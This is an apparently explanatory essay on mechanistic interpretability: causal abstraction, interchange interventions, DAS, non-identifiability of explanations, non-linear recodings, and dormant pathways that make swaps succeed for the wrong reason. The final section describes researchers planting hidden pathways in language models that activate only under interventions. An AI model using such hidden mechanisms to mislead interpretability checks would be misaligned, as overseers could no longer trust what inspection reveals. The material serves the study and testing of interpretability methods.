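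Suppose x3 and x4 stand for the expressions on two faces, and the output stands for "yes" or "no". {H3, H4} represents whether the expressions match, because it compares those two inputs and the answer depends on the comparison in the way the task requires. If the inputs stood for digits instead, {H3, H4} would represent whether the digits match, even though its weights and activations would be the same. What {H3, H4} represents is also narrowed by its later effects, because the later layers don't use information about which input is larger.

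In a trained network, the content may not belong to any particular set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that sets of points in activation space could carry content. For instance, after a rotation, the points on one side of a boundary might mean "same" and those on the other side "different".

The view depends heavily on the assumption that inputs and outputs already have meanings. Geiger and colleagues set aside the question of how they acquire those meanings. The words that go into a language model mean something to the people who wrote them, but they may not mean anything to the model. If they don't, an intermediate cell's functional role alone may not give it a meaning about the world.

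### Tracing an error to a wrong value

Many philosophers hold that something counts as a representation only if it could be wrong. Harding includes this condition for a practical reason. People often study a network because it fails, and a wrong internal value would explain a failure just as a correct value explains a success.

In her hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the relevant activations until probes classify the word as a noun, without changing the probes' predictions about other properties. If BERT then assigns the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word. Errors can also arise elsewhere. For example, Llama-3.1-8B computed the correct sum for a question about months but then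 output the wrong month.

The hand-built equality network makes no mistakes on its 16 inputs, but a researcher can intervene to make a cell's value wrong. On the input (0, 0, 0, 0), setting {H1, H2} to (1, 0) makes the network treat the first pair as different and output "no" instead of "yes". Geiger and colleagues use a similar intervention to show that misrepresentation is possible in the high-level model.

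To get natural errors, we can make the first layer less sensitive:

H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.1)

H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.1)

H3 and H4 change in the same way. The inputs are now ten shapes, with the code 0 for a circle, 0.05 for an oval, 1 for a square and 2 to 8 for the other seven. The codes for a circle and an oval are so close that H1 and H2 both stay silent, as they do for identical shapes. Given a circle and an oval followed by two squares, the network answers "yes", although only the first pair differs. If we set {H1, H2} to (0, 0.9), the state a circle and a square would produce, the answer changes to "no". This correction improves the output, so by Harding's test the cell had misrepresented the first pair.

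### A variable that never errs

This diagnosis assumes that the cell is supposed to represent sameness. Someone could instead propose a variable that has the value "same" if the shapes are identical or if one is a circle and the other an oval. The table below compares the two proposals over all 10,000 inputs, using the same definition for both pairs.

| Proposed variable | Network's answers predicted | Swaps of {H1, H2} predicted | Values the cell gets wrong |
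|---|---|---|---|
| The shapes are identical | 96% | 96% | Circle with oval |
| The shapes are identical, or a circle and an oval | 100% | 100% | None |

The second variable fits better because its definition includes the network's mistakes. We can include any error in a variable's definition this way. If we always choose the variable that fits best, no cell ever misrepresents anything, and the third criterion is never met. Harding's test can't tell us which variable to choose, because the researcher has to choose a property before she can correct the cell's value for it.

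The same choice arises in practice for the subspace that Muratore and Mathis trained, which often transferred the network's wrong choices as well as its correct ones. We could say that the subspace represents the position of the correct option and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents the position of the option the network will choose, in which case the wrong choices are not errors about the variable.

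Geiger and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, such a network implements the more complicated model. But they argue that the simpler, less accurate model may still explain more, because researchers rarely want to explain one fixed network on one complete list of inputs. They see only a sample of the network's behaviour, they may want to know what it will do after more training, and tasks such as summarising a text have no complete list of inputs. Researchers can use a short general algorithm to predict behaviour in all these cases, but a record of past mistakes is little help with new cases.

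Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that locating a model's causal variables helped to predict its behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, it succeeds if it matches the new input to the algorithm it already has. Geiger and colleagues add that people and neural networks both tend to generalise in ways that fit short descriptions. A simple algorithm is therefore a reasonable guess about what a network has learned, but only if the proposed variables correspond to something natural in how the network operates. Without that restriction, far too many algorithms would fit the network, as the triviality results show.

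The reply works best for irregular mistakes, which only a growing list of exceptions can capture. It works less well for the ten-shape network, where a third variable, "the two codes differ by at most 0.1", is almost as simple as sameness and predicts every answer. This variable would also correctly predict that the network treats a new shape with the code 1.04 as a square. Simplicity and generalisation therefore favour the third variable, and the cell is never wrong about it. The network still fails at its task, but on this account it fails because it computes similarity when the task requires sameness.

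We can also set the standard for error in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention that a larger system might treat the network's wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. If further training kept shrinking the 0.1, for example, we would have a reason to say that the cell represents sameness imperfectly. Harding draws on Shea's account, on which content has to help explain how a system performs a task it learned or was selected for. Training on the equality task would then favour sameness as the content. But language models go through several stages of training with different goals, and people use them for tasks that no stage aimed at, so it is often unclear which task should count.

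*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects both the reliance on a task and the third criterion. Saying that a cell represents a property only relative to one task tells us little about other tasks. The paper also argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success within a task, so accuracy and inaccuracy alone explain nothing. In the ten-shape network, for example, if both pairs consist of a circle and an oval, both cells wrongly have the value "same", but the network still correctly answers "yes". Without the third criterion, a cell can count as a representation even if we can't say when it is wrong. But then we can't use misrepresentation to explain the network's failures until we choose a standard for when the cell is wrong.

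### Quantities with no meaning outside the program

The criteria so far concern properties of the input, such as sameness or part of speech. The *strong feature hypothesis* goes further and holds that a network computes entirely with features, each a direction that stands for something people can understand by itself. If so, a complete list of the features would fully describe the network. Some interpretability researchers object that ordinary programs contain quantities that don't fit this description, such as loop counters.

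A program can use a variable that carries no information about the input at any fixed step. Suppose a program multiplies 4 by 3 by adding 4 repeatedly. Its running total goes from 4 to 8 to 12, while a counter goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and then ends the loop. After the second addition, the counter is 2 for every problem that gets that far, so a probe can't use it to predict anything about the problem. Replacing it with its value from the same step of another run also changes nothing. But if we overwrite the 2 with a 3 while the program is multiplying 4 by 3, the program stops early and outputs 8.

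On the functionalist view, the counter still has a clear content, which is the number of additions so far. But we can state this content only if we know the program. The objection is therefore strongest against methods that interpret each feature separately by looking at the texts on which it is active. A high-level model could include the counter as a variable, and a researcher could test this by replacing the counter's value with its value from a different step of the computation.

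It is unclear how often this matters in language models. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it may not need to store a counter for its own steps. A feature that is active on the third item of a list counts items in the text rather than the model's steps, so a probe could find it.

Features can also have clear meanings without being what the network computes with. In the original equality network, the first-layer state (1, 0, 1, 0) means that the first object is larger in both pairs. An SAE with enough features would tend to give this combination a single feature, because that lowers the usual sparsity penalty. But the network adds H1 to H2 and H3 to H4 separately, and never uses the combination as a single variable. A version with ten pairs would need 20 first-layer units, whereas giving each combination in which at least one unit fires its own feature would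 take 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 features.

Such a catalogue can still help sort inputs into cases and check the network's behaviour in each, but it is misleading to treat it as the algorithm. A combination that never occurred in the SAE's training data would have no feature of its own, but the network would process it like any other.

A system may also behave as if it followed a rule or pursued a goal that no unit represents. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may choose one move over another because of the search as a whole, without storing the reason in any one place. A researcher who finds no feature that represents a goal therefore can't conclude that the network won't act as if it had that goal.

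## Why many different variables can fit one network

In the ten-shape network, "the two codes differ by at most 0.1" described the cell better than "the shapes are identical" because it predicted every answer. But often several conflicting descriptions of one network predict every answer and pass every swap, so the tests give no reason to prefer any of them.

### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

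In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can uniquely determine its parameters. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it is small enough for a computer to check every part.

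They searched for explanations in two ways. The first search started from the network. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each remainder, or *circuit*, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that each gate's value follows from the values of the gates before it. The second search started from an algorithm, such as "(x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)". They looked for groups of neurons that behave like the algorithm's intermediate gates under every swap, and left out any such alignment that a larger one contains.

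| Search | What passed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From the network | Circuits that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
| From the network | Readings of these circuits as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 per circuit) |
| From an algorithm | Algorithms with a perfect alignment | 2 of 2 tested |
| From an algorithm | Perfect alignments for these two algorithms | 159 |

The second search could have gone much further, because 56 algorithms for XOR would fit a network of this depth.

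One neuron can have two readings. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the value map puts the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it puts the threshold between 1 and 2. When the other neurons in the layer show whether both inputs are 1 and whether both are 0, the values of the later gates can be computed from the layer under either reading.

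The totals make some of the explanations seem more in conflict than they are. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If one neuron merely copies another, a researcher could assign a variable to either, and few people would say the two choices conflict. The OR and AND readings conflict more seriously because they give the same activation opposite values on the input (1, 0).

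The number of explanations that fit a network grows quickly with its size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that performed the same task.

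Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models do a vast number of tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

They conclude that the current tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, and they leave open whether researchers need one. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Somebody who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise not need a unique explanation, but it matters to somebody who wants to know whether the network computes OR on the way to its answer.

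### Recoding a layer before dividing it into cells

The cells in these searches were groups of whole neurons. DAS instead rotates a layer's activations and divides the new coordinates into cells. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible conversion, or *recoding*, in place of the rotation.

A circuit for the equality task described by Geiger and colleagues shows how much a recoding can contribute. It has two intermediate units. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. D2 is 1 if the right answer is "yes", which the circuit computes from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D2, and D1 affects nothing.

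No unit in this circuit compares the second pair by itself. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 equals D2, so we can recode the two units like this:

B1 = "same" if D1 = 1, otherwise "different"

B2 = "same" if D1 = D2, otherwise "different"

The two-step model with B1 and B2 now passes every swap. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so D1 and D2 are both 1, and we replace B1 with "different" from a source. B2 must stay "same", so D1 and D2 must still be equal after we convert back, which makes both 0. The output changes to "no", as the model predicts. But the conversion wrote this answer directly into D2, so the circuit didn't compute it from the new value of B1.

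### Why any algorithm can fit

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that such recodings exist for any algorithm for a task and any network that meets the five assumptions below. Every layer has a recoding under which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction after every swap, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs.

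- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network choose it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
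- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The hand-built equality network breaks the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) put {H1, H2} in the same state. Larger networks usually lose less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly maps different inputs to different states, if it calculates without rounding. The third assumption can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, but earlier work found that such models can in practice produce nearly every token.

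The proof builds the recoding like a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for a variable and one for everything else. Since no two inputs have the same activations, the recoding can give each input its own code number and write that number into both coordinates. Input 1 becomes (0.1, 0.1) and input 2 becomes (0.2, 0.2). Each coordinate now identifies the input, so it determines the value of every variable on that input.

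If we take the variable from input 2 and everything else from input 1, we get (0.2, 0.1). No input produces this combination, so the recoding can convert it back into any activations not already in use. The two code numbers also determine what the algorithm would answer after this swap, so we choose activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and small changes to them leave the answer unchanged, so there are always unused ones to choose from. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer so that swaps in several layers also work.

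If a layer preserves the input and can trigger each output, the recoding can match its activations to an algorithm's variables, regardless of how the network reaches its answers. Two algorithms with completely different intermediate steps therefore fit the same network equally well.

### Untrained models that pass

The theorem guarantees that a recoding exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used *reversible networks*, which are neural networks whose calculations can also run backwards, and compared them with rotations and with groups of whole neurons.

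One experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained on the equality task to more than 99% accuracy. With rotations as the recoding, the IIA for the two comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. With a reversible network instead, it was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent finding that the network holds the comparisons in its early layers therefore depended on using rotations. The most complex recodings also reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights.

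The researchers then tested models from Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence begins with the first name or the second, and the algorithm answers with the other name. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 million and 70 million do not.

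When the recoding was a reversible network, IIA was perfect in untrained models of every size. The algorithm also aligned with the two small models after training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models become too similar late in training, which would make the names harder to recover.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The proof needs this assumption for runs without a swap, where recoding the activations and converting them back changes nothing, so the network gives its original answer even if it is wrong. A swap between two different inputs usually creates a new combination, for which the recoding can determine the answer. A model that cannot do the task can therefore still have an IIA of 100%.

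An algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% on the equality task with every kind of recoding, which falls short of what the theorem would suggest. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small, since the activations seemed to contain the first object's identity. Geiger and colleagues conclude from this work that the necessary recodings are very hard to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That conclusion is fair for the first-object algorithm, but reversible networks did learn recodings for the two comparisons and for the Pythia models.

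Training also changed how complex a recoding had to be to score well. The largest Pythia model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, so its score is no evidence that the model had learned anything. Versions with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Scores for rotations roughly tracked the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

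### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers met the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early answer was that there must be some mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states, such that changes in one match changes in the other. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy.

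A rock that warms up in the sun passes through a series of physical states, say r1, r2 and r3. Suppose a simple machine goes from state A to state B and back to A. If we label r1 and r3 "A" and r2 "B", the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine. With suitable labels, it could match any other sequence of the same length.

David Chalmers (1996) answered by adding two requirements to the matching sequence, neither of which the labels on the rock meet. First, the system must be disposed to make the right changes even from states it never entered. Second, each part of a computation's state, such as a cell of a computer's memory, must have its own counterpart in the physical system, and the counterparts must affect one another as the parts of the computation do.

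Interchange interventions test what would have happened and assign each variable its own part of the representation. The theorem shows that these two requirements are too weak if the activations can be recoded first. In the lookup table, each coordinate depends on every neuron in the layer, so the parts assigned to the variables are not separate parts of the network in any ordinary sense.

The theorem would no longer apply if we required every part to consist of whole neurons. But this would rule out variables that a network spreads over many neurons, which seem to be common. It also would not guarantee a unique explanation, because Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of explanations using only whole neurons.

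### Allowing only linear recodings

A milder restriction is to allow only rotations. This handles the circuit that computes its answer in one step. A swap under a rotation changes the base's activations by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Two swaps of B1 show why that difference isn't enough here.

| Base (D1, D2) | Source (D1, D2) | D2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
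| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | has to fall to 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | has to rise to 1 |

The difference between source and base is the same in both rows, so a rotation would change D2 by the same amount in both. It can't lower D2 in one row and raise it in the other.

There are also reasons to favor linearity. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Neuroscientists rely on a similar rule of thumb when they fit linear maps from brain recordings to the variables of a model. Researchers have used linear methods to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, and Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. However, most searches have covered only linear codes, so they were unlikely to find any other kind.

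The Pythia results support the same conclusion, because only the rotations' scores tracked the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single set of activations. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they call *onion* representations. As Geiger and colleagues describe them, the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and the vector's size stores the symbol's position in the sequence.

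Suppose, for illustration, that the sizes for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that the symbols A and B have the directions a and b. The sequence A, B, A then becomes

h = 1a + 0.1b + 0.01a = 1.01a + 0.1b

The network encodes the first and third symbols along the same direction, a, so swapping the component along a to change the third symbol also changes the first. To read the third symbol, we must calculate and subtract the larger contributions, which a projection cannot do. A researcher who tried only rotations might wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for each position.

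The evidence on larger networks is less clear. Li and colleagues (2023) reported a non-linear representation of the board in a transformer trained on the game Othello, but Nanda and colleagues later found that they could decode it linearly.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. We may miss variables like those in the onion codes if we allow only linear recodings, but every algorithm fits the network if we allow any recoding. A test that assumes linear codes also can't establish that networks use them.

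### Asking for generalisation or simplicity

Another reply is to test every recoding on inputs that differ from those in its training, since a lookup table learned from some inputs should fail on others. Sutter and colleagues tried this with the Pythia models. The same kind of recoding did very well on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the names had not appeared in training. The result of such a test therefore depends heavily on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

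This test is a useful check on a learned recoding, but the theorem still applies. The recoding in the proof covers every possible input, including all names, so it would pass any such test. The test can show that a search with limited data has found a pattern that extends beyond those data, but not whether the pattern comes from the network or from the recoding. Comparison with an untrained network helps to settle that question.

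We could instead prefer the simplest recoding or explanation that passes. The Pythia experiments give this some support, since simpler recodings succeeded as the model learned the task. But we would need a way to measure simplicity and to decide how much accuracy to give up for it. If a rotation scores 90% and a reversible network with one layer scores 99%, causal abstraction provides no rule for choosing between them. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes. Besides control tasks, they proposed several ways to penalize a probe's complexity, but never agreed on one.

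Preferring simpler explanations also rules out few of those that Méloux and colleagues found. Many of their circuits were equally or almost equally sparse, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think it is more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it would otherwise leave out, and to check it against several criteria at once.

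### Taking constraints from a theory of the domain

Researchers could also use what they know about the task to decide which alignments to consider. Salhan and Voudouris (2025), in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose this for language models. They would treat the rules of linguistics as hypotheses about a model's internal causes, allow only subspaces that are consistent with those rules, and test whether each proposed feature is necessary and sufficient for its effect. They also want a measure of how localised a representation is.

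One example is a rule that changes "n" before "g" to ŋ, the sound at the end of "sing". The rule turns "sen" + "ge" into "seŋge" but leaves "sen" + "de" as "sende". If a model has an internal feature for the rule, switching the feature off should produce "senge", and switching it on in the wrong place should produce "seŋde". Both forms break the rule, so a model that had only memorised correct forms would be unlikely to produce them.

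Predictions this specific make a hypothesis easier to refute, but they don't solve the problem of unrestricted recoding. The theorem applies to any algorithm, including one from a linguistics textbook, and a recoding could supply "seŋde" just as it supplied the answers in the untrained Pythia models. Linguistic rules describe sounds and words but provide little information about the shape a variable should have in activation space, so Salhan and Voudouris's proposal still needs some limit on the recoding, such as linearity.

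A theory of the domain may also be wrong about the model, which could have learned a different rule that produces the same forms. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, hope that analyses of language models will advance linguistic theory. That would be difficult if researchers had already excluded every alignment the theory doesn't allow.

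### Implementation that explains little

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it is much of a problem. They hold that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible recoding makes all the interventions match, however contrived the recoding is. They start from the view that a causal explanation lets us predict what would happen if we changed something. A contrived recoding does this perfectly for the one network and task it was built for. It also lets us change one variable without changing the others.

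In their view, such a recoding often fails to provide a good explanation. They would not want to explain the one-step equality circuit's success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches, even though the circuit counts as implementing the two-step model. They again judge an explanation by whether it predicts new cases, which requires variables native to the way the system works. They expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

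This position keeps the definition of implementation simple, but it shifts the difficulty to defining "native", which nobody has yet done precisely. Some philosophers would rather restrict implementation itself, either to natural mappings or to systems whose states already have the right meanings. The second option needs an account of meaning that doesn't depend only on causal role, because a contrived recoding can supply the causal role too.

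The two equality circuits may behave differently after learning to recognise a new shape. The circuit that compares each pair separately can handle the shape in every combination as soon as it can compare it with the other shapes. The circuit that computes the answer in one step from all four inputs might have to learn many of those combinations one at a time. Anyone who relied on the two-step model would expect the second circuit to handle every combination immediately, and could easily be wrong.

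## Whether swaps show what the network normally does

A swap can change the answer as predicted while putting the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The swap's success then shows what the network can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary inputs.

### States that no input produces

Swapping H1 alone can create such a state in the equality network. The state of {H1, H2} is (0, 1) on the base (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0) on the source (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying H1 from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which none of the 16 inputs produces. Now d1 is 2 and d2 is 0, so

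Y = ReLU(2 − 0.99 × 2) = 0.02

and the network answers "no". The value map "H1 equals H2" gives this state the value "same". The second pair is also equal, so the high-level model would answer "yes". The map is right on every input and wrong here.

If the second pair differs, the state (1, 1) leads to the answer "yes", so later layers always treat it as "different". The rule "same if both units are silent" predicts this correctly, but it agrees with "H1 equals H2" on all 16 inputs, so we could not have chosen between them from recordings. We can trust a value map only on states that some input produces, unless we have tested it on others.

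Such states can also raise the IIA of a wrong cell. If H1 alone carried B1, the swap above should leave B1 at "different" and the answer at "no", and the network does answer "no". The state (1, 1) arises in 16 of the 256 swaps of H1, and all 16 count towards H1's IIA of 69%.

Swapping the whole cell {H1, H2} avoids the problem, because the source always supplies a state that some input produces. Geiger and colleagues point out that constructive abstraction covers only interventions of this kind. But the swapped cell and the rest of the layer can still form a combination that no input produces. This doesn't happen in the equality network, because the two pairs vary independently, so all nine combinations of the two cells' states occur.

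In most networks, swaps can create activations that the network does not normally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for swaps of single coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Enough swaps will produce such points for any shape except a rectangle whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods on language models, including Boundless DAS and SAE reconstructions, and found that each moved the activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

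Some of these new states are harmless. No input puts {H1, H2} in the state (0.5, 0.5), but the sum is 1, so it has the same effect on later layers as (1, 0). Grant and colleagues call a new state *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't, or if it changes the network's behaviour in a way that the test doesn't reveal.

Setting H1 to 200 and H2 to 0 shows the second kind. If the second pair is equal, the network answers "no", as it should when the first pair differs. If the second pair differs too, the answer should be "yes", but Y is ReLU(199 − 0.99 × 201) = 0.01 and the network again answers "no". A researcher who tried only equal second pairs would miss this error. Real experiments are usually less extreme, though Grant and colleagues mention some that multiply a feature's activation by up to 15.

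### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can succeed through an unused pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 2b + c

Unit a varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit b could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only c carries the number from input to output. The table shows the results of swapping along different directions, with a base of 1 and a source of 5.

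| Direction swapped | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| b | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| c | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal between a and b | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal swap works as well as the swap of c, although swapping a or b alone has no effect on the output. The base and the source differ along the diagonal because they differ in a. The swap moves the base along the diagonal by this difference, which also raises b from 0 to 2, and the change in b changes the output.

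The general recipe combines two directions at right angles. One is *disconnected*, which means that it varies with the property but later weights ignore it. The other is *dormant*, which means that it hardly varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did. Swapping along their sum has this effect:

change in output = ½ × (source − base along the disconnected direction) × effect of one unit of the dormant direction

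In the example this is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4, exactly the difference between the two inputs.

MLP layers can contain many such pairs. In GPT-2-small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so its outgoing weights map a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total, to zero.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers used DAS to find two directions for the position, one in this MLP and one in the residual stream just after it, and tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The first column of figures shows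 how much of the model's preference for the right name a swap removed on average. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

| Swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
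| The same, without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part, which has no effect through later weights, is removed. Swapping the whole MLP does nothing useful. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, though "disconnected" is only an approximation here, meaning that the part doesn't affect three important later heads.

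In another test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Training can't have stored the name's position in random weights, so this is good evidence that the search itself can create the effect. They expect the same problem in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream, so they recommend searching the residual stream itself and checking which components write to the learned direction and which read from it.

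The problem also affects fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, a well-known method that rewrites a fact by slightly changing one MLP's weights has nearly the same effect as intervening along a single direction. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain an earlier finding that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

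### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion. Several inventors of DAS reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard the results as ordinary facts about distributed representations and raise three more specific objections.

Removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In the three-unit network, the output depends on the hidden units only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the c direction doesn't point exactly along it. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of c that doesn't affect the output, the swap keeps only 20% of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

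This calculation depends on whether the remaining part is restored to its full length. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line it spans, which amounts to restoring the full length. Wu and colleagues say that restoring the length would make their objection stronger, but the arithmetic shows that the objection would become weaker.

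| Direction | Effect kept at reduced length | Effect kept at full length |
|---|---|---|
| c | 20% | 100% |
| Diagonal between a and b | 40% | 100% |

The wrong direction does better on the test at reduced length. At full length, both directions give the same result because both leave the same line, (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test is unreliable in this network, though it separates the two directions found in GPT-2.

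A second objection is that swapping along the direction in the MLP rarely changes the answer. It flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the measure based on preferences. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same behaviour, so swaps in three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer.

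The third objection is to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction only needs to return the source's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences were new.

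The two groups agree on most of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name's position, they reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree about what a pathway that never shows up in normal operation tells us. In the three-unit network, we can divide the effect of replacing the input 1 with 5 among three directions at right angles:

4 (diagonal) − 4 (other diagonal) + 4 (unit c) = 4

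Wu and colleagues interpret this as a network that copies its input in two ways at once, as in x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues accept that after a suitable rotation of the hidden units, the diagonal would look like the normal route and c would look like part of a dormant pair. In a language model, however, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends on treating the boundaries between the model's components as real, and they can cite many findings that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that strong signals happen to cancel exactly in many layers.

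### When a part has more effect than the whole

Makelov and colleagues consider the learned direction in the residual stream faithful, but swapping it removed more of the preference than swapping the whole residual stream did. Results like this are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as a swap of the entire activation vector.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace the excess largely to how DAS is trained. They prove that the effects of directions at right angles approximately add up to the effect of the whole vector, as they do exactly in the sum above. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, keeps improving as the effect gets stronger, so training favours directions that leave an opposing part of the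 vector unswapped.

The last activation vector before the output allows a test of this, because swapping all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On film reviews, swapping along a direction that DAS found in a small Qwen model changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole review. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than exceed it, largely removed the excess in all fourteen models tested. In earlier layers, DAS often found an effect even where swapping everything had no detectable effect, mostly because its swap changed what later attention heads attended to.

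IIA can hide this excess because it depends only on which answer scores highest. The comparison with a whole-layer swap works only when the swap should produce the source's own answer. When a swap should change one variable and keep the others, as in the equality task, swapping the whole layer changes too much to serve as a standard.

### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows for certain which swaps in a real model succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) therefore built hidden pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway is inactive on all the test sentences and activates only when an intervention pushes the model beyond its usual range. The researchers could then switch the pathways off and repeat a swap to check whether its success depended on them.

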